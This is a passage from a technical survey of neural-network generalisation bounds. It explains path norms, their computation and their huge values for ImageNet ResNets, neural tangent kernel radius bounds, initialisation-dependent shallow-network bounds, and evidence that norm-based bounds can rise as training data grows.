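where the matrix A(x) contains only zeros and ones and records which paths are on and where each one starts.

The same formula covers networks with biases and skip connections. A bias, a constant added to a unit's incoming sum, counts as a path that starts at that unit with an input of 1. A skip connection, which carries a signal past one or more layers, adds shorter paths.

### Rescaling, slopes and layer norms

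As the first section showed, rescaling a hidden unit leaves every path product unchanged. The unit's incoming sum also keeps its sign, so the same paths stay on. Φ and A(x) are therefore unchanged, and so is any norm of Φ.

Rescaling changes the derivatives of Φ. *Path-conditioned training* (2026), which uses the path-lifting to choose how to rescale a ReLU network, gives the exact rule. If rescaling multiplies a weight by 10, the derivative of Φ with respect to that weight falls to a tenth of its previous value. Rescaling can therefore affect how a network trains even though the path norm stays the same.

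The formula also shows why the path norm limits the Lipschitz constant. As long as no unit switches on or off, the output is linear in the input, and its slope along each coordinate is the sum of the weight products along the active paths from that coordinate. The magnitudes of these slopes add up to at most the path norm, so if no input coordinate changes by more than t, the output changes by at most t times the path norm. A straight line between any two inputs crosses finitely many regions, each with a fixed set of active units, so adding up the changes along the line gives the same limit for that pair.

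The corresponding layer norm is the largest sum of weight magnitudes entering any one unit of the layer. The path norm up to a unit is the sum, over all paths that end there, of the product of the weight magnitudes along each path. This equals a weighted sum of the path norms up to the units feeding it, so the largest path norm in a layer is at most the layer norm times the largest in the previous layer. For a network with one output, the path norm is therefore at most the product of the layer norms. The path norm equals this product once every hidden unit has been rescaled so that its incoming weight magnitudes sum to 1.

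Without rescaling, the difference between the path norm and the product of layer norms can be arbitrarily large. Consider a network with one input and two hidden units. The first unit has incoming weight 1,000 and outgoing weight 0, and the second has incoming weight 0 and outgoing weight 1,000. The network always outputs zero and its path norm is zero, but the product of its layer norms is a million. However, the path norm can exceed the product of spectral norms. In the third row of the first section's table, the path norm is 2.4 and the product of spectral norms is 1.79.

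### Computing the norm in one forward pass

The first section showed how to compute the path norm of a plain ReLU network by replacing every weight with its absolute value, setting every input to 1, running the network once and adding up the outputs. Any biases are also replaced by their absolute values. This works because no ReLU then receives a negative input, so the ReLUs have no effect.

This recipe fails if the network contains max-pooling. Suppose two inputs feed a max-pooling unit through weights of 1. The two paths give a path norm of 2, but the unit outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Gonon and colleagues, who extended the path norm to modern networks, correct this by having each max-pooling unit sum its inputs during the calculation. An average-pooling unit over K inputs needs explicit weights of 1/K. With these changes, a single pass computes the path norm. This takes 15 milliseconds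 on a data-centre graphics processor for ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers of weights.

### From 2^D to the square root of D

Let D be the depth, meaning the number of weights on the longest path, and let r be a limit on the path norm. Suppose that there are m training examples with d input coordinates each. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro's bound of 2015 allowed skip connections, but not biases or multiple outputs. It was of order

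2^D · r · √(ln d) / √m.

Golowich and colleagues later reduced the dependence on depth to √(D + ln d), but their bound applied to networks with a limited product of layer norms, rather than a limited path norm. According to Gonon and colleagues, Barron and Klusowski obtained the same factor for the path norm in 2019, for fully connected networks with one output and no biases. With 18 layers and 150,528 input coordinates, the factor multiplying r/√m falls from about 900,000 to about 5.5.

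The remaining factor r can't be improved in general. Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, prove a lower limit on the Rademacher complexity of ReLU networks whose product of layer norms is at most r. It is

r · s / (2√2 · √m),

where s is the largest root-mean-square value of any input coordinate. The proof uses pairs of ReLU units that together compute (r/2)·x_j, a linear function of one coordinate. Because the path norm is never above the product, the same lower limit applies to networks with path norm at most r. It doesn't contain D, so it leaves open whether the √D in the upper bound is necessary.

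### The peeling argument

Golowich and colleagues bounded the Rademacher complexity by peeling off one layer at a time. This argument does not carry over directly to a general network with a limit on its path norm. A network with skip connections may not have separate layers to peel. Rescaling can also make any single weight arbitrarily large without changing the path norm, so limiting the path norm does not provide the limit on each layer that the argument uses.

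Gonon and colleagues first fix the scale of each hidden unit. Working from the inputs to the outputs, they divide each hidden unit's incoming weights by the sum of their magnitudes and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number. In the two-unit network, the first unit's incoming weights become (3/7, 4/7) and its outgoing weight becomes 1.4. The function and the path norm stay the same, but the magnitudes of each hidden unit's incoming weights now sum to 1 (or 0, if they are all 0). The magnitudes of the weights entering the outputs sum to the path norm, which is at most r.

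Each training input xᵢ is given a random sign σᵢ, and the signed sum of a unit u is Σ σᵢ u(xᵢ). An output is a weighted sum of the units that feed it, and the magnitudes of the weights sum to at most r, so its signed sum is at most r times the largest absolute signed sum among those units.

Each of these units applies an activation function to its own weighted sum. A contraction lemma shows that, on average over the random signs, the ReLU does not increase the largest signed sum. Without the ReLU, the unit computes a weighted sum whose weights have total magnitude 1, so its signed sum is at most the largest absolute signed sum among the units feeding it. Repeating this argument backwards along the connections reaches the inputs after at most D steps.

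The lemma does not allow absolute values, and removing them introduces a factor of 2 at each step. The lemma also applies to only one type of activation at a time, so the proof treats the types separately and adds their contributions. Units that only add their inputs contribute 1, ReLU units contribute 2, and each type of pooling contributes 2. Ordinary max-pooling is one type, and taking the second-largest input is another. With P types of pooling, each step therefore introduces a factor of 3 + 2P.

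Max-pooling required a new contraction lemma because its output depends on several inputs. The lemma replaces the maximum of K inputs with their sum, but gives each input its own independent set of random signs. The number of sets can therefore grow by a factor of K at each step.

Only signed sums of input coordinates remain at the end of the proof. Because the signs mostly cancel, a typical sum grows like √m. The bound must also include a factor of (3 + 2P)^D and a maximum over roughly K^D times as many sums. Taking an exponential and then a logarithm, as Golowich and colleagues did, reduces their combined effect to a term that grows with √D.

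### The theorem for modern networks

Let the network have d input coordinates and c outputs, and let every input coordinate have magnitude at most B, with B at least 1. Suppose that the loss changes by at most λ per unit change in the outputs, measured in Euclidean distance. If training always returns a network with path norm at most r, the generalisation gap in the loss, averaged over draws of the training data, is at most

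The bound is 4 · λ · B · r · C / √m, where C = √( D·ln((3 + 2P)·K) + ln( d·c·(3 + 2P)/(1 + P) ) ).

Here K is the largest number of inputs to any pooling unit, or 1 if there is no pooling. Pooling units must not have biases. Other units may, in which case the formula counts one additional input coordinate that is always 1. A standard concentration argument gives a version that holds with high probability, under mild conditions on the loss.

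For cross-entropy, λ is √2. For the margin loss it is 2/γ, which gives

error on new data ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + 8·B·r·C / (γ√m).

The theorem covers ResNets, VGG networks and most other convolutional image classifiers of the ReLU era. The number of input coordinates appears only inside a logarithm because B limits each coordinate instead of the length of the whole input. This is an advantage over bounds that use the length, since an image with 150,528 coordinates can have a Euclidean length of up to 388 times its largest coordinate. The width and the number of weights don't appear in the bound, so they can affect it only through the path norm.

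### The test on ImageNet

Gonon and colleagues evaluated the theorem for ResNets on ImageNet, using 1,268,355 training images. Each image has 150,528 input coordinates, the largest of which is about 2.64 after normalisation. There are 1,000 classes, and the only max-pooling layer takes the largest of nine values. The table lists the part of the bound that doesn't depend on the weights, 4BC/√m, and the path norms of standard pretrained networks. The L2 path norm is the square root of the sum of the squared path products.

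| Network | 4BC/√m | Path norm (L1) | L2 path norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.088 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 250 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.11 | overflow | 110 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.14 | overflow | 2.0 × 10⁸ |
| ResNet-101 | 0.19 | overflow | 2.9 × 10⁹ |
| ResNet-152 | 0.23 | overflow | 8.9 × 10¹⁰ |

The values in the second column are small, so the bounds are large because of the path norm rather than the constants. The cross-entropy of such networks is usually between 1 and 2, and a bound of about that size would be informative. For ResNet-18, this would require a path norm of about 10 or less, but the actual path norm is 1.3 × 10³⁰, which gives a bound of about 1.6 × 10²⁹. For the deeper networks, the path norm exceeded the largest 32-bit floating-point number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

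The margins are too small to make the bound useful. The largest margin on any training image is about 30, and dividing 10³⁰ by 30 makes little difference. If γ is set above 30, every training example counts as an error, so the bound on the error rate is above 100%.

Pruning can reduce the path norm without a loss of accuracy. Gonon and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, removed the smallest 20% of the weights in each convolutional layer and the smallest 10% in the final layer, reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training, and trained again. They repeated this 19 times, which left about 1.4% of the convolutional weights. The path norm fell from about 10³⁰ to about 10¹⁷, a large drop because setting one weight to zero removes every path through it. Test accuracy was higher than that of the full network for the first 11 rounds, and was still far above chance after all 19.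 But this was a single run, and a path norm of 10¹⁷ is still about 16 orders of magnitude too large.

Gonon and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on subsets ranging from one thirty-second to half of the images and found no clear trend in the path norm as the number of images increased. The path norm appeared to depend more on the number of passes through the data than on the number of images. The section on experiments covers how well the path norm tracks test error across networks.

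The calculation also departs from the theorem's assumption that training and test images are of the same kind, because the networks were trained on randomly cropped and otherwise altered images. Gonon and colleagues acknowledge this difference but ignore it. It probably matters little next to a discrepancy of 30 orders of magnitude.

### Why the path norm is so large

Gonon and colleagues suggest several ways to narrow the gap. One is to replace the path norm with the average slope of the network over the regions where its inputs actually fall. The path norm adds the magnitudes of all the products, which corresponds to a worst case in the proof where every input switches on every path at once. For any one input, many of the paths are off.

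Inactive paths probably explain only part of the gap. ResNet-18 has 17 layers of ReLUs. If half the units in each layer were inactive and the weights were spread evenly, roughly one path in 130,000 (2¹⁷) would be active, so leaving out the inactive paths would reduce the norm by about five orders of magnitude.

Cancellation between positive and negative products, which the path norm ignores, could account for much more. If the signs were random and independent, the sum of all the products would typically be about as large as the L2 path norm, which is 250 for ResNet-18. The path norm is far larger than the L2 path norm because the network has so many paths, at least 10⁵⁵ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The signs in a trained network are not random, so 250 is not an estimate of its slope, but the comparison shows how much adding up magnitudes can inflate the bound. A bound based on average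 slopes would take both cancellation and inactive paths into account.

Gonon and colleagues list several other possible improvements. A max-pooling unit with nine inputs passes on only one of them, but the path norm counts the paths through all nine. A more careful treatment of pooling in networks like ResNets reduces C for ResNet-152 by almost half, which is negligible here. The proof also doesn't use the fact that a convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions. A generalisation bound based on the L2 path norm would start from much smaller numbers, but it would need a new proof. The L2 norm is also far above 10 for ResNet-50 and deeper networks.

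### Comparing two sets of weights

The path-lifting also gives a limit on how much a network's output changes when its weights change. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, prove that for two sets of weights w and w′ in the same architecture,

change in the outputs at x ≤ max(1, largest coordinate of x) · ‖Φ(w) − Φ(w′)‖₁,

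where the left side adds up the changes in all outputs and "largest" refers to magnitude. The distance on the right is the path metric, the sum of the absolute changes in all path products.

Earlier bounds of this kind use the largest change in any single weight. For a fully connected network with ten layers of width 100, layer norms of at most 2 and input coordinates of at most 1, one such bound multiplies that change by about 500 million. The largest change also depends on how the weights are scaled. The first two rows of the first section's table describe the same function and have a path metric of zero between them, but one weight differs by 36.

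The theorem requires that no weight change sign between w and w′, because otherwise the path metric can be zero between networks that compute different functions. For example, a network with one hidden unit computes ReLU(x) if both of its weights are 1, and −ReLU(−x) if both are −1. The product of the weights is 1 in both cases, so the path metric is zero, but at x = 1 the outputs are 1 and 0.

The proof follows a curve from w to w′ along which the set of active paths changes only finitely many times. Between these changes, the output is an inner product of the path-lifting with a fixed set of active paths, so it can't change by more than the path-lifting does. The curve is chosen so that the lengths of these pieces add up to no more than the path metric between w and w′. The same inequality leads to a generalisation bound through covering numbers, but Gonon and colleagues report that this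 bound is looser than the one from the peeling argument.

Pruning is a more direct application. Setting weights to zero can only reduce the magnitudes of path products, so the path metric between the original and pruned networks is the path norm before pruning minus the path norm afterwards, which takes two forward passes to compute. An earlier version of the paper, *Path-metrics, pruning, and generalization* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024), scores each weight by how much the path norm falls when that weight is removed, and prunes the weights with the lowest scores. On a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, with 40% of the weights removed and the network then trained further, this method matched the accuracy of ordinary pruning by weight size. A random rescaling before pruning substantially reduced the accuracy of the ordinary method but did not affect the path-based one.

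Without the random rescaling, large weights tended to have high scores, and the two methods removed many of the same weights. This suggests that ordinary training leaves each unit's incoming and outgoing weights fairly balanced. If so, extreme scaling is unlikely to be the main reason that norm-based bounds are loose for such networks, and an invariant measure may have less of an advantage in practice than in the artificial examples.

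### Attention and other activations

The framework does not cover attention, which transformers, including most current language models, use to combine information from different positions in their input. Attention assigns weights to the positions using a softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Doubling the scores doesn't double the result, so the rescaling argument fails, and the output is no longer a sum of fixed path products switched on or off. Smooth replacements for the ReLU, such as SiLU, also fail the rescaling condition. Gonon and colleagues think the framework could plausibly be extended to leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero.

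For transformers, researchers can still use the norms of individual weight matrices. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) uses these norms to bound the size of the activations at each point in the network, then calculates a Lipschitz bound layer by layer. This handles attention, but it again combines the worst cases of separate matrices, even if no input produces them together.

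## Bounds from distance travelled and the neural tangent kernel

"NTK radius" refers to two linked quantities. One is the distance the weights can move from their starting values while the network stays nearly linear in them. The other is the kernel norm of the learned function, which is the shortest distance the weights must move to produce that function in the linearised network. Training can be lazy if the weights can fit the labels by moving less than the first distance. Unlike the path norms of the previous section, which include the random starting weights, these quantities measure only what training changed.

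### The shortest movement that fits the labels

Let Δ be the change in all the weights, and g(x) the gradient of the output at input x before training. The linear approximation from the first section is then

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + g(x)·Δ,

where f₀ is the network before training. Suppose that f₀ is zero for every input. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, arrange this by giving pairs of units in the last hidden layer the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, so that they cancel.

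Put the gradients at the m training inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix Z, and the labels in a vector y. The linearised network fits the labels if ZᵀΔ = y. With more weights than examples, this equation has many solutions. Any part of Δ perpendicular to all the columns of Z makes the movement longer without changing a single training output, so the shortest solution is a combination of the columns, Δ = Zc. Substituting this gives Hc = y, where H = ZᵀZ holds the NTK values for every pair of training inputs. If H is invertible, then c = H⁻¹y, and the squared length of the movement is cᵀHc. Hence

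‖Δ‖ = √(yᵀH⁻¹y).

Gradient descent on the squared error reaches the same solution in the linearised network. Each step is a linear combination of the columns of Z, so the total movement has no component perpendicular to their span.

The other quantity, the distance over which the linear approximation holds, grows with the width h. Li and colleagues show that if no layer's weight matrix in a ReLU network with L hidden layers moves by more than R in spectral norm, the error of the approximation is at most of order L^(8/3)·R^(4/3)/h^(1/6), up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed error, the permitted R grows like h^(1/8), so doubling R takes 256 times the width. The movement needed to fit the labels approaches a fixed value as the width grows, because H does. A wide enough network can therefore fit its labels without leaving the region where it is nearly linear.

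### The bound for two-layer networks

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) turned this radius into a generalisation bound in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*. Their network has one layer of h ReLU units with outgoing weights fixed at +1/√h or −1/√h. Every input has length 1, and gradient descent trains only the incoming weights, starting from small random values.

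The gradient for one unit's incoming weights is the input times the outgoing weight if the unit is on, and zero if it is off. The inner product of the gradients at two inputs is therefore the inner product of the inputs, multiplied by the share of units that are on for both. If θ is the angle between the inputs, this share approaches (π − θ)/2π in a wide random layer, which gives

H_ij = cos θ · (π − θ) / 2π.

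Each diagonal entry is ½. In the informal statement of the theorem, the trained network's expected loss on new data is at most

√(2·yᵀH⁻¹y / m)

for any loss that changes by at most 1 per unit change in the output.

This matches the first section's term for linear functions, 2BR/(γ√m), with B = √(yᵀH⁻¹y), γ = 1, and R = 1/√2, the length of the gradients. The difficult part of the theorem is proving that gradient descent on the real network stays close enough to gradient descent on the linearised one.

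The bound doesn't contain the network's width, but its proof requires the network to be very wide. Arora and colleagues build on a convergence theorem by Du and colleagues that requires a width of order at least m⁶/λ⁴, where m is the number of training examples and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of H. With 50,000 examples, m⁶ alone is about 1.6 × 10²⁸. Li and colleagues also object to the assumption that λ stays above zero, because λ tends to zero as the training set grows.

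### Two training examples

For two inputs separated by an angle θ, the diagonal entries of H are ½ and the off-diagonal entries share a single value b. The eigenvectors of H are (1, 1), with eigenvalue ½ + b, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue ½ − b. If the two labels are equal, y lies along (1, 1), so yᵀH⁻¹y is 2/(½ + b). If they are opposite, it is 2/(½ − b).

| Angle between inputs | b | Radius, equal labels | Radius, opposite labels |
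|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 60° | 0.167 | 1.73 | 2.45 |
| 10° | 0.465 | 1.44 | 7.56 |

At 10° the inputs are nearly the same, so almost any weight change that raises one output also raises the other. This makes equal labels easier to fit. Fitting opposite labels requires separating two outputs whose gradients are nearly identical, which takes a movement more than five times as long. With m = 2 the bound equals the radius, so it is vacuous in every row for a loss between 0 and 1, but it ranks the labellings sensibly.

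The same eigenvalues control the speed of training. In the linearised network, a gradient step of size 1 multiplies the error along each eigenvector by 1 minus its eigenvalue. At 10°, 3.5% of the error remains after one step if the labels are equal, but 70% remains after ten steps if they are opposite.

For m examples,

yᵀH⁻¹y = Σ (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ,

where vᵢ and λᵢ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of H. Labels that lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues give a small radius. Arora and colleagues found that the true labels of two-class problems from MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR had this property to a much greater extent than random labels. Their bound separated the two cases clearly, and the networks also fitted the true labels faster, so one calculation addresses two observations from the random-label experiment.

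Random labels spread over all the eigenvectors, including those with tiny eigenvalues. If each label is an independent random sign, the average of yᵀH⁻¹y is the sum of the reciprocals 1/λᵢ. The eigenvalues add up to m/2, so this sum is at least 2m. The bound is then typically 2 or more, so it correctly gives no guarantee for memorised noise. The bound depends only on the training data, so one can compute it before training, unlike a bound based on the norms of a trained network.

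### Deep networks and faster rates

In 2019, Cao and Gu extended this approach to deep networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch of examples at each step. They defined the "neural tangent random feature" class as all functions f₀(x) + g(x)·Δ where Δ is within a chosen distance of zero. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the deep version of the bound has order L·√(yᵀH⁻¹y/m), where H is now the deep network's kernel matrix, and Cao and Gu's convergence result requires a width of order m⁷.

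These bounds shrink like 1/√m. Li and colleagues prove a rate of 1/m for deep ReLU networks trained by ordinary gradient descent, under the assumption that the data are separable by the NTK with margin γ. Roughly, this means that a weight movement of length 1 in the linearised network gives every example the correct sign with a margin of at least γ. A movement of length 1/γ then gives every example a margin of at least 1, so 1/γ² takes the place of yᵀH⁻¹y as the squared radius. The expected logistic loss on new data (the two-class form of cross-entropy) is of order

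L⁶ / (γ²m),

with logarithmic factors left out. Halving it takes only twice as many examples.

The proof compares training with a fixed reference network that has a low training loss and lies near the starting weights. At each gradient step with step size η, the squared distance to the reference falls by at least η times the current loss minus 3η times the reference's loss. Training therefore moves the network closer to the reference for as long as its loss is more than three times the reference's. Adding up the steps confines the whole run to a ball whose squared radius is

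F = (squared distance from the start to the reference) + 3ηT · (training loss of the reference),

where T is the number of steps. Li and colleagues then bound the Rademacher complexity of the networks in this ball, which leads to an expected loss of order L⁴F/m. This argument does not use the smallest eigenvalue of H, so it avoids their objection to the earlier theorems.

Earlier bounds with a 1/m rate covered only networks with one hidden layer, or deep networks with smooth activations, for which the bound included a factor exponential in depth. A factor of L⁶ grows much more slowly, but it is still large. With ten layers and γ = 0.1, L⁶/(γ²m) stays above 1 until m reaches 100 million examples. The theorem also requires a width of order L¹⁶/γ⁸, which is 10²⁴ for the same network. These figures omit constants and logarithms, but they are far from any network in use.

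### Distance without the kernel limit

A bound can also depend on distance from initialisation without assuming that the network is nearly linear in its weights. The covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues does so if the starting weights are its reference matrices, but it measures the distance by summing row lengths, and that sum can be √h times the Frobenius norm of the movement.

Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Towards understanding the role of over-parametrization in generalization of neural networks*, proved a bound for ReLU networks with one hidden layer that uses the Frobenius norm instead. Let W₀ and W be the hidden weights before and after training, and V the output weights. For inputs of length 1 and a fixed number of classes, the bound has order

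( ‖W₀‖·‖V‖_F + ‖W − W₀‖_F·‖V‖_F + √h ) / √m,

where ‖W₀‖ is a spectral norm and the subscript F marks Frobenius norms. The starting weights remain in the first term because the output layer can combine the random hidden units in many ways even if they never move. The √h term is a problem for wide networks. With a width of 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 13,007 examples, it contributes about 4.5 before any constants.

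Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, reduce the dependence on width to a logarithm by combining distance from initialisation with the path norm. For a network with one output, they define

κ = Σ |vⱼ| · ‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖,

where vⱼ is the outgoing weight of hidden unit j, and wⱼ⁰ and wⱼ are its incoming weights before and after training. The movement of each unit is a Euclidean length, whereas the path norm of the previous section used a sum of magnitudes. A unit that moves a long way adds little to κ if its outgoing weight is small.

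Their theorem covers any activation function with bounded slope. For a ReLU network with one output, inputs of length 1, and a loss between 0 and 1 with slope at most 1, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

generalisation gap ≤ Õ( ‖v‖·a₀/√m + κ/√m + √(ln(1/δ)/m) ).

Here a₀ is the root-mean-square length, over the training inputs, of the vector of hidden outputs before training. Lei and Xie state that this contribution does not grow with width under Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that sets the variance of the starting weights from the size of the layer. If the variance instead stays the same as units are added, a₀ grows like √h.

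In the two-unit network of the first section, training moved only the first unit's incoming weights, from (3, 3) to (3, 4), and its outgoing weight is 0.2. This gives κ = 0.2, compared with 2 for the same path norm measured from zero. But because κ is measured from a nonzero reference point, it lacks the invariance under rescaling that originally motivated the path norm. If the first unit ends at (30, 40) with outgoing weight 0.02, or at (0.6, 0.8) with outgoing weight 1, the function is the same, but κ is 0.92 in the first case and 3.26 in the second.

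It also rules out the usual proof, which rescales every unit to a standard length. Lei and Xie instead split the output into the part due to the starting hidden weights and the part due to their movement. They directly bound the contribution of units that have barely moved. For the others, they factor out |vⱼ|·‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖, which sums to at most κ over all units, leaving the change in each unit's output divided by the distance the unit moved. They group these ratios by that distance, which doubles from one group to the next, and each group has a small Rademacher complexity. Combining the groups for all h units adds only a logarithmic dependence on h.

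By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, κ is at most ‖W − W₀‖_F·‖v‖. The two are equal if all units move equally far and have outgoing weights of equal size. If only one unit moves and every outgoing weight is 1/√h, κ is smaller by a factor of √h, which is 512 at a width of 2¹⁸. Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity of ReLU networks whose movement and output weights have bounded Frobenius norms. It matches their upper bound for that class up to a logarithmic factor, as long as the permitted movement is well above the smallest norm among the units' initial weight vectors.

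### A non-vacuous bound at width 2¹⁸

Lei and Xie tested the bound on two-layer ReLU networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST. The training set has 13,007 images (6,742 ones and 6,265 sevens), resized to 32 × 32 pixels. The widths range from 2⁶ to 2¹⁸, and the widest network has about 268 million weights, more than 20,000 per training image. A second task used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles, with widths up to 2¹⁷. They trained each network with SGD until its training error fell below 0.1, for at most 20 passes through the data on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10, and repeated every run with five random seeds.

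With all constants included, Lei and Xie's bound stayed below 1 at every width on both tasks. They report the values only as plotted curves. They also computed seven earlier bounds for the same networks, including those based on the weight count, the product of Frobenius norms and the ordinary path norm, as well as the covering bound and the 2019 bound of Neyshabur and colleagues. None of these stayed below 1 in all settings. On MNIST, κ hardly changed with width and was much smaller than the path norm measured from zero.

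A value below 1 is a weak guarantee on a two-class task, where random guessing achieves an error of about 50%. The bound also limits only the generalisation gap, so a guarantee for new data must add the training loss, which here counts every margin below 1 as at least a partial error. Both tasks are easy, and short training probably helps keep the weights near their starting values. The theorem covers only fully connected networks with one hidden layer, and Lei and Xie leave deep and convolutional networks as open problems. Even so, the result is a large advance on bounds that exceed 1 by many orders of magnitude, and it doesn't require the network to behave like a kernel method. The section on experiments covers whether plain Frobenius distance tracks test error across many trained networks.

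### What linearised networks predict

The kernel account predicts that labels with a smaller kernel norm are easier to learn. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) tested this in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* by replacing the labels of CIFAR-10 images. They computed the eigenfunctions of a network's NTK before training and labelled each image with the sign of one eigenfunction. These eigenfunctions are the counterparts of the eigenvectors vᵢ, defined on all possible inputs. Later eigenfunctions have smaller eigenvalues, so the theory predicts that labels made from them are harder to learn.

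The prediction held for both the linearised and the real networks. Validation accuracy fell steadily from early eigenfunctions to late ones across several architectures. A ResNet-18 also took more steps to fit the later eigenfunctions, and its weights moved further from their starting values.

The kernel was much worse at predicting how accurate a network would be. On the eigenfunction labels, the linearised networks clearly outperformed the real ones. On tasks where a flat boundary in pixel space separated two classes, convolutional networks were far more accurate than their linearisations, although the same tasks were hard for both. When the task was to separate the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, some networks were much more accurate than their linearisations, but mostly with large training sets. With few examples, the weights didn't have to move far and the linear approximation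 was better.

### The wrong sign as data grows

The bounds above contain the kernel norm divided by √m, so they shrink with more data only if the norm grows more slowly than √m. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, measured the norm's growth for kernels taken from ResNets. Most of these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and regression with their kernels was fairly accurate. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the kernel of a pretrained ResNet-34 gave a test error of 19.0%, compared with 15.9% for training the whole network further.

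For regression that fits the labels exactly, the norm of the solution is √(yᵀH⁻¹y), the radius derived above. With the kernel of an untrained ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), this norm grew faster than √m, so the norm-based estimate rose as examples were added, while the error on new data fell. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern for other networks and datasets. They conclude that the true labelling has a kernel norm large enough to treat as infinite.

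They also computed the correlation between the norm estimate and the actual squared error on new data, across many training set sizes and regularisation strengths. For the best regularisation at each size, they fitted both quantities to a power of the training set size m. A negative exponent means the quantity falls as m grows.

| Kernel and dataset | Correlation | Exponent of actual error | Exponent of norm estimate |
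|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained ResNet-18, Fashion-MNIST | −0.584 | −0.166 | +0.121 |
| Pretrained ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −0.641 | −0.162 | +0.044 |
| Pretrained ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | −0.507 | −0.124 | +0.166 |
| Pretrained ResNet-50, Flowers-102 | −0.786 | not fitted | not fitted |
| Pretrained ResNet-101, Food-101 | −0.483 | −0.099 | +0.188 |

Every correlation is negative, and every fitted exponent of the norm estimate has the wrong sign. A different formula does predict the error from training data. Generalised cross-validation, which dates from the 1970s, divides the training error by a correction based on the kernel's eigenvalues, and its correlation with the actual error was at least 0.979 on all five datasets. It gives an estimate, not a guaranteed upper bound, and Wei and colleagues prove its accuracy only under an assumption about random matrices.

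These results are compatible with those of Arora and Ortiz-Jiménez and their colleagues, who compared different labels on similar amounts of data, whereas Wei and colleagues kept the labelling fixed and changed the amount of data. The kernel norm can rank labellings by difficulty and still fail to predict how the error falls as the training set grows. Wei and colleagues used kernel regression, where the linear theory is exact, so differences between real networks and their linearisations can't explain this failure.

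### Why a fixed kernel cannot describe learned features

In lazy training, a total movement of length R is spread over h units, so a typical unit's weight vector moves by about R/√h. If R is 10 and there are a million units, it moves by about 0.01. A unit with 1,000 incoming weights drawn from a standard normal distribution starts with a weight vector of length about 32, so its direction hardly changes and the unit responds to almost the same inputs after training as before. The network's output can still change a lot because the small changes across all the units add up.

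The features of the linearised network are the entries of g(x), which depend on the architecture and the random starting weights but not on the labels. Two linearised networks with the same architecture and starting weights would have the same features, even if one were trained to separate cats from dogs and the other to separate indoor from outdoor scenes. Training only changes how the network combines these features. If a trained network contains a unit that came to detect ears because doing so helped with the task, the fixed kernel cannot explain it.

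The kernels of real networks change during training. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tracked the NTK of LeNet, a small convolutional network, and found that a growing share of the label vector lay along the kernel's first 50 eigenvectors. The kernel's alignment with the function being learned increased much more than its alignment with other functions. The change in the kernel improved test accuracy for some networks on the five-against-five CIFAR-10 task. But when the labels came from the 400th eigenfunction, a linear model with the trained network's kernel had much lower test accuracy than one with the starting kernel, even though it fitted the training data faster.

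Pretraining shows how much the change in the kernel can affect the error. For an untrained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, Wei and colleagues measured an error exponent of −0.014, so doubling the training set reduces the squared error by about 1%. After pretraining on ImageNet, the exponent was −0.124, a reduction of about 8% per doubling. The labels align better with the pretrained kernel's leading eigenvectors, although its eigenvalues decay more slowly, which would usually make learning harder.

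The theorem does not cover the kernel from the end of training, because it requires a class of functions fixed before seeing the data, and that kernel depends on the training labels. A kernel from pretraining on separate data avoids this problem, but the bound then does not explain how the network learned its useful features. Lazy training also affects adversarial robustness, which the section on robustness theory covers.

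## Proofs of what such bounds cannot do

The growth that Wei and colleagues measured in kernel norms also occurs in ordinary deep networks, where it can make a generalisation bound rise while the test error falls. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) reported this in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* and constructed examples in which no choice of norm could fix the bound. Their paper started a debate about whether the problem lies in the norms or in the proof method that all these bounds share.

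### Norms that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, using SGD with one example per step. They stopped each run once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, so that networks trained on different amounts of data would be comparable. They then fitted each quantity as a power of m, the number of training examples.

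The test error fell like m^(−0.43), where m is the size of the training set. The distance from initialisation grew at least like m^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to m. Dividing that product by √m still leaves it growing roughly like √m. The covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues and the PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues both rose at least like m^0.68. Doubling the training set therefore cut the test error by about 26% and raised the bounds by about 60%.

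| Setting | Exponent of test error | Exponent of bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, γ = 10 | −0.43 | +0.68 |
| Standard network, γ at the median margin | −0.43 | +0.48 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | −0.35 | −0.066 |
| Standard network, 32 examples per step | −0.44 | −0.23 |

A larger margin level γ lowers the bounds but doesn't stop them from growing with m. Even when γ is set to the median margin, so that half of the training examples count as errors, the bounds grow like m^0.48.

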